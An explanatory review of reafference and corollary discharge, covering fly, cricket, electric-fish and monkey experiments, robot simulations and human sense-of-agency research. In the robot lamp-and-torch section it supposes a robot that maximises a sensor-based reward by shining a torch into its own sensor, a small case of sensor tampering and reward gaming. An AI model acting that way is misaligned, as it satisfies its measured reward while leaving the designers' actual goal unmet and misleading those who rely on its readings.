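# How agents can tell the changes they cause in their own observations from changes in the world

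## The task and the terms it needs

An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a fly, a person, a robot or a computer program. Whenever it acts, it changes what it senses. Turning the head sweeps the whole scene across the eye, and a robot that drives forward sees the wall ahead grow larger. Sense organs respond to these changes just as they respond to changes from outside, so the agent needs another way to tell which ones it caused. Physiologists have argued for well over a century about how animals do this. Roboticists and machine-learning researchers came to the problem later, because a system that learns from its own experience will learn the wrong lessons if it mistakes outside changes for effects of its own actions.

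*Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2023) quotes the standard illustration, which the German physiologist Erich von Holst published in 1954. A person who shakes a tree branch and a person who rests a hand on one while the wind shakes it feel the movement through the same receptors in the skin and joints. The first person feels reafference, the part of a sensory change that the agent's own action caused, and the second feels exafference, the part that came from outside. Someone who shakes a branch on a windy day feels both through the same hand, already added together.

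### The fly in the striped cylinder

Four years before that passage appeared, von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950) opened *Das Reafferenzprinzip* ("The Reafference Principle") by asking what the central nervous system does with the sensory input that a movement command causes. This reversed the usual question in research on reflexes, which is what movement a given stimulus sets off. Hoffmann (2018) translates the opening passage in *Anticipations in Perception and Action Control*.

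Their best-known evidence came from a fly walking inside a cylinder with vertical black and white stripes. (*On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation* (Heisenberg and Wolf, 1979) identifies it as *Eristalis*, a drone fly, though some later accounts call it a blowfly.) When the cylinder rotated, the fly turned with it, following it closely. This optomotor reflex helps a fly that a gust has knocked off course. If the whole scene slides to one side, the fly has probably drifted, and turning in the same direction as the scene corrects the drift. But when the cylinder stood still and the fly turned of its own accord, the stripes moved across its eyes in much the same way, and the reflex did not turn it back. The fly's response therefore depended on something besides the visual motion.

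The reflex stays active while the fly moves voluntarily. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt showed this by twisting the fly's head through 180 degrees about its long axis, which swaps the positions of the eyes and reverses the direction in which the scene appears to slide. In a rotating cylinder the fly now turned the wrong way, as expected. In a stationary cylinder, once the fly began a turn in either direction, it kept circling. If the reflex switched off during voluntary movement, the fly in the stationary cylinder would have turned about as normally as it did before its head was twisted.

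So visual input still affected the fly during its own turns. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed that when the motor centre commands a turn, it also sends a copy of the command to the part of the nervous system that handles vision. Fukutomi and Carlson (2020) describe the steps in *A History of Corollary Discharge*. When a normal fly turns left, it sees the scene slide right. The copy of the command cancels the visual signal from this slide, so the reflex has nothing to react to. When the fly with the twisted head turns left, it sees the scene slide left. The copy now adds to the visual signal instead of cancelling it, and the reflex pushes the fly further left. This makes the scene slide faster, and the fly spins.

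The experiment shows less than many retellings suggest. Heisenberg and Wolf recall that Mittelstaedt pointed out a year later, in 1951, that the behaviour does not require a copy. It is enough that the fly's own urge to turn adds to the reflex. In a simple model, let c be the commanded turning speed, g the strength of the reflex and ω the speed at which the fly actually turns. In a normal fly the reflex opposes the turn, so ω = c − gω, which gives ω = c/(1 + g). The fly turns more slowly than commanded, but it still turns. With the head twisted the sign flips and ω = c + gω. If g is 1 or more, this equation has no steady solution in the direction of the command, and the fly turns faster and faster until it reaches its physical limit. The model therefore produces the spinning without a copy. It does imply waste, because a fly that follows the cylinder closely must have a strong reflex, and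 with g = 9 it would need a command ten times as large as the turn it makes.

Heisenberg and Wolf themselves found much better evidence for a copy, in a different fly. They glued fruit flies to a torque meter, which measures how hard a flying insect tries to turn while it is held in place. The flies produced bursts of torque about half a second long, which match the quick turns of free flight. During these bursts the experimenters moved the surrounding panorama. The fly did not respond when the panorama moved as the fly's own turn would have moved it, but tried to turn quickly and vigorously when the panorama moved the opposite way. If the reflex had been switched off, the fly would have responded to neither movement, and if the command had merely overpowered the reflex, the fly would have responded to both. The result fits only a signal that carries the direction of the expected motion.

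### From a copy to a prediction

Roger Sperry, a neuropsychologist in the United States, reached a similar idea in 1950 without knowing of the German work. As Fukutomi and Carlson describe it, he rotated one eye of a swellfish by 180 degrees and covered the other with foil, and the fish swam in circles. He then removed parts of the brain and the balance organs in turn. The circling stopped only when he removed the region of the midbrain that received input from the rotated eye. Sperry called the internal signal a corollary discharge, since it follows from the motor command as a corollary follows from a theorem.

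Many authors use "corollary discharge" and "efference copy" as synonyms, but the difference is worth keeping. A corollary discharge is any signal about the effects of a movement that an animal's motor system sends to its sensory system. It may cancel the expected input, dampen a sense for a moment, or sharpen it. An efference copy is a copy of the motor command itself ("efference" is the physiologist's word for an outgoing signal), so it is one form of corollary discharge.

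A literal copy of the command, though, cannot do the job that von Holst and Mittelstaedt gave it. As Hoffmann points out, the command for an eye movement specifies contractions in at least three pairs of muscles, while the result is a shift of signals across the retina, and one cannot be subtracted from the other. Something must first translate the command into the sensory change it will probably cause, so the useful part of the "copy" is a prediction.

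Engineers split this task between a forward model and a comparator. The forward model predicts the next observation from the current one and the action taken. (An inverse model infers the action from the observations before and after it.) The comparator subtracts the predicted observation from the actual one. Engineers usually attribute the difference, called the residual, to changes in the world.

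That practice fails whenever the forward model is wrong. Hoffmann gives two human cases. Patients with polyneuritis, a nerve inflammation, get weaker feedback than normal from their muscles, and when they press a hand against a wall, they report that the wall seems to give way a little. The physician Kornmüller paralysed people's eye muscles with curare, and when they tried to look to the right, they saw the whole room jump to the right. In both cases, the forward model predicted the input a healthy body would produce, and people mistook the mismatch with the input from their impaired bodies for movement in the world.

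### A robot with a lamp and a torch

The rest of the notation is a slightly trimmed version of Wilkins and Stathis's. The state s is everything in the environment that affects what happens next. The observation x is what the agent's sensors deliver, and it usually depends on only part of s. The agent picks an action a using a policy π(a | x), which gives the probability of each action given the current observation. A prime marks the next moment, so x′ is the observation that follows x. The comparator computes the residual as x′ − f(x, a), where f is the forward model.

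Now take a robot in a room, with a single light sensor. The sensor's reading is a plain sum:

reading = sunlight + lamp + torch

The lamp lights the room and adds 30 to the sensor reading when it is on. The torch also adds 30, but it shines straight into the sensor and lights nothing else. With both off, sunlight alone initially gives a reading of 40. The robot turns on the lamp and the reading rises to 80. Its forward model predicted 70, so the robot attributes the residual of 10 to an increase in sunlight.

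The sum comes out right only because the robot already has the correct figure for the lamp, and it can learn a wrong one from ordinary experience. Suppose that a timer inside the robot makes it turn the lamp on at seven every morning, just as sunlight is adding 10 to the reading. Every morning the reading goes from 40 to 80. A robot that only records what tends to follow its action will conclude that the lamp adds 40, when it really adds 30. The hour of the day is a confounder, a hidden cause of both the action and the observation, which makes them vary together. The light sensor does not measure the hour, so the robot cannot detect the mistake from its data. Wilkins and Stathis note that animals face the same problem, because the condition of the body can influence an action without being part of what the animal observes. They assume that their own formal set-up has no such confounders,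 and admit that this may not be realistic for living things.

The remedy is an intervention, written do(a), which means setting an action regardless of what would normally cause it. Suppose a coin toss determines each day at seven whether the robot turns on the lamp. The reading rises by 40 on mornings with the lamp and by 10 on mornings when the robot takes the null action, which is to do nothing, so the lamp adds 30 units. The sun is still climbing at seven, but the robot's action no longer depends on the hour, so the sun adds the same amount on both kinds of morning and cancels when one rise is subtracted from the other.

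An agent can misattribute changes in two ways. Over-attribution is taking an outside change for one's own doing, as the robot with the timer does when it attributes all 40 units of the morning rise to itself. Under-attribution is taking one's own doing for an outside change. A robot would do this if its lamp had grown brighter since it learned its forward model and it attributed the extra light to the sun. Kornmüller's subjects did something close to this when they saw a jump that they expected only because of their own command.

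Over-attribution is easy to miss when the outside influence never varies. Wilkins and Stathis discuss a two-legged robot that learned its forward model while walking on a flat surface, then successfully used the residual to keep its balance on slopes. Gravity acted throughout training, so the model learned its effect along with those of the robot's own movements. This does no harm on Earth, but they argue that the robot would fail to stabilise itself on Mars.

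People make both errors too. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) connect them with disorders in which patients fail to recognise their own part in an outcome, or believe they caused outside events. They list separating self-caused changes from outside ones among five things that brains do to build a working model of the world. They observe that none of the five is central to how developers now build generative AI or AI for robots, but leave open whether such systems need them.

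### Three questions about one reading

The torch has played no part so far. It matters because it makes quite different events look identical to the sensor.

| What happens | Sensor reading | Light in the room |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp goes on, sunlight stays the same | 40 to 70 | 40 to 70 |
| The torch goes on, sunlight stays the same | 40 to 70 | stays at 40 |
| The robot does nothing, sunlight rises by 30 | 40 to 70 | 40 to 70 |
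| The lamp goes on, sunlight rises by 10 | 40 to 80 | 40 to 80 |

When a reading changes, the robot has to work out whether it caused the change, and if so, whether it did so by changing the world or by changing the sensor. It also has to decide whether the change should count towards its goal.

A forward model and a comparator can determine whether the robot caused a change in its reading. If the robot did nothing and the reading went from 40 to 70, the model predicted 40, and the residual of 30 is due to the sun. If the robot turned on the lamp, the model predicted 70 and the residual is zero. Turning on the torch gives the same prediction and residual. In both cases the robot correctly concludes that it caused the change, but the subtraction can't distinguish a brighter room from a dazzled sensor. To tell them apart, the robot needs a model of how its readings are produced or a second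 source of information about the room. Using the torch instead of the lamp is a small case of sensor tampering, which means changing what the sensors report without changing what they are meant to measure.

Whether a change should count depends on the job. If the robot has to keep the room bright enough for someone to read, the lamp's 30 units count and the torch's do not. If it has to log the daylight, it must subtract both. The same is true for animals. The weakly electric fish that Fukutomi and Carlson describe emit electric pulses both to signal to one another and to sense their surroundings. A fish's own pulse is noise when it is listening for its neighbours, but when it is probing for objects, it needs to sense the distortions in that pulse.

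Designers usually express an artificial agent's job as a reward, a number that the agent receives after each action and learns to maximize over time. Suppose that the designers want a bright room and set the reward equal to the sensor reading. The lamp and the torch then each earn 70. A robot with a flawless forward model would predict this, even though it knows that it caused the torch's change in the reading and that the room is still dim. If the designers also reduce the reward by any amount for power use, and the torch uses less power than the lamp, the torch earns the higher reward.

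## Sending a copy of the command to the senses: how animals do it

The fly experiments suggest that the motor system sends a signal to the senses, but they reveal little about what the signal does there. Recordings from single neurons have since revealed two main designs. Gating makes a sense less responsive while the animal moves. Cancelling leaves the sense at full strength and subtracts a prediction of the input that the movement will cause.

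A sensory input is the sum of s, the part the animal causes, and e, the part from outside. A gate passes on k(s + e), where k is a fraction between 0 and 1. A canceller passes on s + e − p, where p is the predicted self-caused part. A gate needs only a signal that the animal is moving. A canceller must predict what the movement will add to the input, which takes more neurons and some way of learning. Whitford and Ford (2026), in *A primer on corollary discharges*, report motor-to-sensory signals in animals from nematode worms to humans, which in simpler nervous systems mainly filter sensory input and hold back reflexes.

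### The cricket's gate

A male field cricket sings by rubbing its forewings together. The song reaches about 100 decibels at the source, and the cricket's ears are on its front legs, so it hears itself at close to full volume. Poulet and Hedwig (2003), in *Corollary Discharge Inhibition of Ascending Auditory Neurons in the Stridulating Cricket*, recorded from two neurons that carry sound information up to the brain. One, AN1, responds best to the pitch of cricket song. The other, AN2, responds best to higher pitches and probably helps a flying cricket detect bats.

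The neurons might respond less to sound during song because the noise tires them or because the moving wings send back a signal that dampens them, rather than because of a copy of the command. To test these explanations, Poulet and Hedwig removed one wing from some crickets, which then made the singing movements in silence. In others, they isolated the central nervous system, which kept issuing the commands for song although no wing moved. The neurons still responded less to sound, in time with the commands, which only a signal from the motor system could explain.

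They also measured how much the gate weakens responses to outside sounds. They played sounds through a loudspeaker to silently singing crickets and counted spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal. AN1 responded to an imitation of cricket song at 337 spikes per second between chirps and 97 during them. For AN2, which they tested with a higher-pitched sound, the figures were 353 and 108. In both neurons about 30 per cent of the response got through, so k is roughly 0.3. The gate therefore cut exafference, which the cricket would presumably benefit from hearing. If it cuts the cricket's own song by the same fraction, that song still drowns out a rival's as much as it would without the gate.

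Inhibiting the response to its own chirps helps a singing cricket hear better afterwards, because loud sound reduces AN1's sensitivity. After Poulet and Hedwig played loud imitation song to resting crickets, AN1 fired 4.4 spikes per burst in response to a quieter test sound, instead of 5.6. The timing of the inhibition also limits how much it interferes with hearing other sounds. Inhibition peaks at the point in each wing stroke where the cricket's own sound would drive AN1 hardest, weakens at other points, and is gone between chirps.

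Poulet and Hedwig (2006), in *The cellular basis of a corollary discharge*, traced the inhibition to a single type of neuron that runs through several segments of the body. According to *A History of Corollary Discharge*, this neuron plays no part in producing the song. Activating it suppressed the auditory neurons, and inactivating it during song removed the suppression.

A sense can also become less responsive during movement without a copy of the command. In crayfish, some visual neurons stop responding to moving objects while the eye moves, even when an experimenter moves it. There is no command to copy in that case, so feedback from the moving eye must be enough to suppress the response. This is why physiologists put so much work into preparations in which the animal issues commands but can't move.

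### The electric fish and its negative image

Mormyrids, the weakly electric fish of the previous section, also use gates. In the pathway that detects neighbours' pulses, a copy of the fish's own discharge command briefly blocks the first relay. A brief block is enough because the fish's own pulse is short. In the separate pathway that the fish uses to probe for objects, the copy instead boosts responses that arrive 6 to 11 milliseconds after the command.

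Neither method would work for the fish's third electric sense, which detects the faint, slowly changing fields of worms and insects. The fish's own pulse affects these receptors for about 100 milliseconds according to *A History of Corollary Discharge*, or about 200 according to *Generalization of learned responses in the mormyrid electrosensory lobe* (2019). Blocking the receptors' signals for that long would also block the signals from prey.

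The neurophysiologist Curtis Bell found out what the fish does instead by using curare, which paralyzes the muscles and also stops the electric organ from discharging. The fish still issues a discharge command for each pulse it would have produced, and an electrode beside the tail detects these commands. The experimenter can then deliver an artificial pulse after each command or leave it out.

At first the command alone had no effect on the neuron that Bell was recording. When he paired each command with an artificial pulse, the neuron paused and then fired a burst. After several minutes of pairing, this response had almost disappeared. When Bell then switched the pulse off, the neuron responded to the command alone with roughly the inverse of its original response, firing more during the former pause and less during the former burst. This response also faded over the following minutes. If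 the fish had merely become less sensitive, the neuron would not have responded when the pulse stopped. The inverted response was the prediction, which physiologists call a negative image, and it was visible because there was no longer any input for it to cancel.

Later experiments showed how the circuit builds this image. The copy of the command is brief but the ringing is long, so the fish first has to spread the copy out in time. Relay neurons do this by making a large set of nerve fibres, called parallel fibres, fire at different delays after the command, which together cover the whole period of ringing. The parallel fibres connect to cells that also receive the signal from the electric receptors. These cells resemble the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, the part of the brain responsible for most fine motor learning.

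Each connection then weakens if its fibre's input arrives just before the cell fires a particular broad kind of spike, and strengthens if the input arrives just after it. Neuroscientists call this an anti-Hebbian rule, because the better-known rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb strengthens inputs that arrive just before a cell fires.

If the ringing makes the cell fire more than usual about 40 milliseconds after each command, a fibre that fires at that delay keeps delivering its input just before the extra spikes. Its connection therefore weakens, and the cell receives less excitation at 40 milliseconds. If the ringing instead silences the cell at 70 milliseconds, few spikes occur then to weaken the fibres active at that delay, so their connections grow stronger and the cell receives more excitation. The strengthening and weakening balance once the cell fires evenly throughout,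 which happens when the combined input from the fibres offsets the effect of the ringing at every delay.

A toy version for a single delay shows the arithmetic. The residual on each pulse is r = s − p, and after each pulse the prediction moves part of the way towards the input:

new p = p + ηr

Here η is the learning rate. If η is one half, the self-caused input is 30 and the prediction starts at zero, the first three pulses leave residuals of 30, 15 and 7.5. An experimenter then removes the input.

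| Pulse | Self-caused input s | Prediction p | Residual r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 30 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 26.25 | −26.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 13.1 | −13.1 |

The jump to −26.25 corresponds to the upside-down response that Bell saw, and the halving after it corresponds to the fading.

Once the fish has finished learning, p = 30. If a worm then adds 5 to the input, the residual is 5, which is the worm's contribution. A gate with the cricket's k of 0.3 would pass on 10.5, of which 9 comes from the fish and 1.5 from the worm.

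The toy version also has a weakness. If the worm stays put and adds 5 on every pulse, the residuals shrink from 5 to 2.5 to 1.25 as the prediction comes to include the worm's effect. A slower learning rate delays this, but it also slows the response when the fish's own pulse changes. Bell's neuron took minutes to adapt, which suggests that real fish learn far more slowly than one half per pulse.

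Changing the learning rate cannot fix a deeper problem. The rule depends only on what regularly follows the command, so if an outside event happened to do so, the rule would cancel it as readily as a real effect of the discharge. The robot whose timer switched its lamp on at sunrise made the same mistake. A fish would make it too if a hidden cause drove both its discharges and changes in its surroundings.

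Mammals have a similar circuit in the dorsal cochlear nucleus, one of the first stations for sound in the brain. *A History of Corollary Discharge* describes an experiment in which researchers played sounds to mice while the mice licked. Neurons there came to respond less to sounds that kept coinciding with the licking but still responded reliably to outside sounds during licking, whereas a gate would have muffled both. According to the review, the timing signal in circuits like this need not be a copy of the command, since feedback from the movement could supply it.

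### Head movements in monkeys

The balance organs of the inner ear measure how the head moves, and their nerve fibres carry the same signal whether a monkey turns its own head or someone turns it. Many neurons at the next relay, the vestibular nuclei, respond strongly when someone turns the monkey's head but only weakly when the monkey turns it. Some of these neurons drive reflexes that steady the body against a push. If they responded fully to voluntary movement, the reflexes would oppose every turn of the head.

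Brooks, Carriot and Cullen (2015), in *Learning to expect the unexpected*, tested whether this difference depends on a prediction that the monkey can update. Monkeys turned their heads back and forth between two targets 50 degrees apart. After at least 20 ordinary turns, a motor began to resist the movement, at first cutting its top speed by about half. The monkeys made more than 60 turns against this load. Towards the end of this phase, the experimenters sometimes switched the load off for a single turn (a catch trial), and finally they removed it for good.

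Throughout, they recorded 20 neurons in the vestibular nuclei and 21 in the fastigial nucleus, which carries output from the cerebellum to the vestibular nuclei. The table gives each group's average sensitivity, in spikes per second for every degree per second of head speed.

| Condition | Vestibular nuclei | Fastigial nucleus |
|---|---|---|
| Passive turn | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Active turn, before the load | 0.13 | 0.10 |
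| First active turns with the load | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| After about 50 turns with the load | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Catch trial | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| First turns after the load is gone | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Later turns without the load | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When the load was first added, the neurons responded to the monkey's own movement as they would if someone else had caused it. As the monkey learned to push harder and its head regained its usual speed, the response declined at about the same pace. On catch trials the full response returned immediately, though by then the unexpected turn was the one without the load. A simple gate can't explain this, because the suppression depends on the prediction and not just on whether the monkey is moving.

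Plain subtraction doesn't fit the data either. Suppose the monkey expects its turn to reach 170 degrees per second and the load holds it to 85. Subtraction gives 85 − 170 = −85, so a neuron with a sensitivity of 0.46 should fire about 39 spikes per second below its resting rate. On catch trials, when the head moves faster than expected, it should fire above that rate. But the neurons responded as they would to a passive turn of the same speed, whether the head moved slower or faster than expected. Brooks and colleagues accept that these neurons do not encode the difference between expected and actual movement.

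Their behaviour looks more like a gate controlled by a comparator. An earlier study by Roy and Cullen, which *A History of Corollary Discharge* summarises, proposed that the brain compares the feedback it expects from the neck muscles with the feedback it gets, and that the inhibition reaches the vestibular neurons only if the two match. When they don't, the whole signal goes through. This is a crude way to attribute movement. A monkey that meets a new load is still causing most of its head's movement, yet for the first few turns these neurons respond as if it caused none. The crudeness may be useful for a balance reflex, though, because a body that isn't moving as planned probably needs steadying.

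The prediction probably comes from the anterior vermis, a strip along the midline of the cerebellum. *Cerebellar Purkinje cells combine sensory and motor information to predict the sensory consequences of active self-motion in macaques* (Zobeiri and Cullen, 2024) reports Purkinje cells there that respond both to the movement and to the command for it. The combined output of about 40 of these cells could account for the cancellation signal, though no single cell carried it.

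Two lobes at the other end of the strip appear not to work this way, although many theorists assumed that the rest of the vestibular cerebellum did. In *Ground-truth encoding of self-motion in the primate cerebellar nodulus and uvula*, Mildren and Cullen (2026) recorded Purkinje cells in these lobes in two monkeys that either slid their heads forwards and backwards or sat still while a motor produced the same motion. Across 95 cells, the average sensitivity was 19.8 spikes per second for each metre per second squared in both conditions. When the monkeys moved their heads on a moving sled, the cells responded to the sum of the two motions. When the experimenters held the head still while the monkey strained to move it, there was a command but no movement, and the firing of the 60 cells tested did not change.

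These lobes therefore signal all of the head's movement, while a neighboring region predicts and removes the part of the signal caused by the monkey's own actions. This makes sense because a monkey that leans forward on purpose still has to adjust its muscle tone and blood pressure to the new posture. An earlier study in rats, however, found that these lobes responded differently to active and passive movement. Mildren and Cullen suggest several possible reasons, including that the rats' own head movements were faster than the passive ones the researchers compared them with.

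### Can an agent manage without a copy or a prediction?

Some animals clearly use the copy. Silencing one cricket neuron restores the cricket's hearing during song. In monkeys, certain visual neurons begin responding to an object about 80 milliseconds before an eye movement that will bring it into their view, and this early response weakens if researchers interrupt the pathway that signals the coming movement. But animals may have evolved to use copies and predictions even though other solutions exist, and two sets of simulations address this possibility.

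Garner and Egbert (2022), in *Embodiment enables non-predictive ways of coping with self-caused sensory stimuli*, simulated a robot with two wheels and two light sensors that had to drive to a light and stay near it. A neural network of ten neurons controlled the wheels. Each wheel's motor interfered with the sensor on its own side, so that half of every reading came from the light and half from the motor. Because the two halves were added together and the network had access to its own motor signals, it could in principle have predicted the interference and subtracted it. Garner and Egbert let a genetic algorithm, which copies and mutates the better performers over many generations, find whatever worked, rather than training the network to subtract the interference. The algorithm started from networks that could already reach the light when there was no interference.

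They tried three kinds of interference, and the best network did not predict and subtract any of them. In one version, a motor interfered with its sensor only when the motor ran above half power. The best robot kept its left motor below that threshold, at a median of 38 per cent of full power, compared with 82 per cent for its ancestor. In some situations it let the right motor run fast and interfere with the right sensor, while it kept the left sensor free of interference and pointed at the light.

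In another version, the interference grew with the square of the motor's power, so the robot could not avoid it. The winning robot drove backwards until the light suddenly appeared at close range in its right sensor, and its right motor surged only then. The interference coincided with the light and strengthened the signal.

The last kind of interference rose and fell continuously, and could change ten times as fast as the light from the robot's surroundings. With the network's sensor thresholds, the reading stayed high only if there was light, and dipped repeatedly if there was none. The robot also circled the light more slowly, which made the two rhythms easier to tell apart.

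Each of these robots' strategies had a drawback. The robot that avoided interference was slower, and the one that faced rapid interference could miss very short flashes. The robot that timed its surges came to depend on the interference. When Garner and Egbert switched it off completely, the robot reached the light from only 2 of 12 starting arrangements.

The result shows that an agent can do well despite self-caused input without predicting it. The search may still have missed a predictive solution that works at least as well, because an algorithm that starts from a working robot tends to find solutions close to the one it has. Garner and Egbert also grant that if the self-caused and outside inputs were identical, the robot might need more than the input to tell them apart. Their robots avoided this problem by changing how they moved until the two inputs differed. The robot with the lamp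 could similarly switch the lamp off before measuring the daylight. If it has to measure with the lamp on, it must know how much light to subtract.

*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares agents that know which actions they have taken with agents that make predictions without a copy of their commands and must infer their actions from what they have observed. Active inference is a theory of the brain in which an agent holds a probabilistic model of its surroundings and chooses actions that it expects to lead to the observations it prefers. Some of its supporters argue that animals have no access to their own motor commands and don't need it. On this view, the brain specifies the sensations that a movement should produce, and reflexes carry out the movement.

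In a small T-shaped maze, ten agents that received a copy of their own actions and ten that did not had 100 attempts of four steps each to learn the way to a goal. The agents with a copy reached it consistently from attempt 33, apart from a few later lapses, and those without a copy from attempt 36. In a grid of nine squares, the first attempt on which every agent succeeded was attempt 37 for the group with a copy and attempt 38 for the group without. Both groups then became less reliable, with larger drops in success among the agents without a copy.

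An agent that knows its past actions needs only one set of beliefs about where it has been. Without that knowledge, it needs more computation because it must keep a separate set for every sequence of actions it might be following. With four possible actions, the maze's three moves allow 4³ = 64 sequences, and the grid's four moves allow 256. Ten moves would allow more than a million. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* acknowledges that this growth currently rules out larger simulations.

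Both mazes were also easier for the agents without a copy of the command than an animal's environment would be. The agent could observe its position directly, each action always had the same effect in a given square, and nothing else moved the agent. Once it had learned those effects, a change of square was good evidence of the action that had caused it. If wind sometimes pushed the agent one square to the left, an agent without a copy that found itself one square to the left could not be sure whether it had stepped or been blown there. If the wind had moved it, an agent with a record of its commands would know that it had chosen to stay where it was.

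## Deciding whether a sensation is one's own: how people do it and fail

An agent with a record of its commands can tell its own step from a gust of wind if it knows exactly where it is and its steps always work. People usually face a harder problem. Someone who taps a table and feels a jolt in the fingertip knows about the tap, but a neighbour may have knocked the table at the same moment. Subtracting the predicted jolt from the felt one doesn't settle whether the neighbour did, because predictions are imperfect and usually leave a difference even when nothing outside has changed.

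Eye movements show roughly how large that residual is. When people follow a moving target with their eyes, the image of the still background slides across the retina, and the brain subtracts a prediction of the slide. *Does Chronic Idiopathic Dizziness Reflect an Impairment of Sensory Predictions of Self-Motion?* reports that healthy people predicted 78 per cent of the slide on average in one experiment and 85 per cent in another. If the eyes turn at 10 degrees per second, this leaves a residual of roughly 2 degrees per second. People do see the background drift a little, which psychologists call the Filehne illusion.

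The brain can also predict only roughly when a touch should arrive, because signals from the skin take time to reach it, and both the movement and the signals vary from one occasion to the next. Even when a sensation matches the prediction exactly, the person may not have caused it. If someone's tap misses the table and a neighbour's knock happens to feel like the expected jolt, subtracting the prediction leaves no residual, and they take the knock for their own tap.

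### The comparator account

The psychologist Chris Frith proposed in 1992 that people tell what they have done by using a comparator, which checks sensations against predictions. On this account, a sensation feels like one's own doing if it matches the prediction and like the work of something else if it doesn't. Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the experience of causing one's own movements and, through them, outside events.

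Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999), in *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*, tested the idea on tickling. People moved the arm of one robot with their left hand, and a second robot copied the movement and stroked their right palm. They rated this touch as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant than the same touch from a robot moving on its own. The experimenters then delayed the second robot or rotated the direction of its stroke relative to the hand's movement. According to *The Cerebellum Contributes to Somatosensory Cortical Activity during Self-Produced Tactile Stimulation* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 1999), the touch became steadily more tickly as the delay grew from 0 to 200 milliseconds and as the rotation grew from 0 to 90 degrees. The left hand made the same movement and the palm received the same stroke throughout, so if moving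 simply dulled touch, the delay and the rotation should have made no difference.

*The Cerebellum Contributes* also describes brain scans of six volunteers. Either the volunteer or an experimenter moved a rod that brushed soft foam against the volunteer's palm. Areas of the cortex that handle touch were less active when the volunteers moved the rod themselves. Activity in the cerebellum correlated with activity in these areas when the volunteers moved the rod, but not when the experimenter did. This fits the evidence from monkeys that the cerebellum supplies the prediction, but six people is a small sample, and a correlation between two regions doesn't show which drives the other.

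People can also learn to expect a delay between their movement and the touch it causes. Kilteni, Houborg and Ehrsson (2019), in *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, had 30 people tap a sensor with the right index finger, which made a motor tap the left one. After 500 taps without an added delay, an immediate 2-newton tap felt about 0.14 newtons weaker than the same tap did when the right hand was at rest, and a tap delayed by 100 milliseconds felt no weaker. After 500 taps with that delay, the immediate tap felt stronger than before and the delayed tap weaker. People who changed more in one respect tended to change more in the other (a correlation of 0.47), as one would expect if the predicted time had shifted. In a separate experiment, after 30 people got used to a delay of 150 milliseconds, they judged the delayed touch the more ticklish of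 two on 65 per cent of trials, down from 73 per cent.

A similar effect appears in the brain's response to speech. In the usual experiment, which Whitford and Ford describe, people say "ah" repeatedly while electrodes on the scalp record the response of the auditory cortex, and a few minutes later they listen to a recording of themselves. The response is smaller during speech than during playback. During speech, it is also smaller when people hear their normal voice than when equipment distorts the voice before it reaches their ears, so the brain must predict something about the sound itself as well as its arrival.

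### Why each side thinks the other hit harder

The weakening of self-made touch is large enough to cause trouble between people. *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) measured it in 12 people. A motor pressed on each person's left index finger for three seconds with a force of 0.5 to 2.75 newtons, and the person then tried to reproduce that force. People consistently pressed too hard when they used their right index finger, but came much closer to the target when they controlled the motor with a joystick. Compared with the joystick, direct pressing added 0.53 newtons at the low end, and the force people applied rose 49 per cent more steeply with the target force. Shergill and colleagues conclude that a force feels about half as strong when people make it themselves.

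They made this measurement to explain an earlier experiment, in which six pairs of people took turns pressing on each other. A motor first pressed on one person's finger with 0.25 newtons. Each person had instructions to return exactly the force they had just received, and neither knew what the other had been told. The force rose by 38 per cent per turn on average, and by 3.2 newtons over eight turns. Both people were presumably honest about what they felt, and each would have had reason to say that the other had pressed harder.

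*Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* (2025) models the same task as division instead of subtraction, with the brain scaling down a self-made sensation by an amount that depends on the prediction. A self-made touch therefore seems weaker than the same force from outside, and because the prediction is noisy, its perceived strength should also vary more from trial to trial.

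Everyone in the force experiments knew who was pressing. The experiments measure how strong a sensation feels, which is indirect evidence about whom people credit with causing it. *Modelling sensory attenuation as Bayesian causal inference across two datasets* (Eckert, Fuehrer and colleagues, 2025) raises two further difficulties for the comparator account. A moving limb is also less sensitive to probes applied by an experimenter, even though the person's own command did not cause them. The loss of sensitivity can also begin as much as 400 milliseconds before the movement.

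### Other clues to authorship

The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that people infer what they have caused after the event, much as they would infer what someone else has caused. In his theory, called apparent mental causation, people conclude that they caused an event if they had a matching thought just before it and there is no other obvious cause. *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan* (2026) presents this theory alongside the comparator account.

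Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley published a well-known experiment in 1999 on how people judge whether they intended an action. Two people shared control of a computer mouse and moved a cursor over a screen full of small objects, stopping every so often. One of them was secretly working for the experimenters and on some trials steered the cursor to a chosen object. The real participants heard the object's name through headphones, and they rated these forced stops as more intended if they heard it one or five seconds before the stop than if they heard it 30 seconds before or just after. Their own movements did not cause the stop in either case, so the difference must have come from the timing of the thought.

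Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, argue that both theories are partly right because the brain combines predictions made before an action with inferences made after it, weighting each clue by its reliability. Someone typing on a familiar keyboard can rely on prediction. Someone whose light switch works only sometimes has to rely more on context, such as whether anyone else is in the room. *A Predictive Processing Model of Perception and Action for Self-Other Distinction* cites a supporting experiment by Moore and colleagues, in which prior beliefs had more influence when predictive clues were missing.

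An extension of this account, described in *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* (2026), separates two stages. In the first, the match between prediction and feedback mostly produces a feeling of agency, which people have without thinking about it. In the second, the brain combines the result of the comparison with instructions, beliefs and context to form a judgement of agency, which people can report and defend. This distinction helps explain why a person in the tit-for-tat experiment can feel a press as weak and still know who made it.

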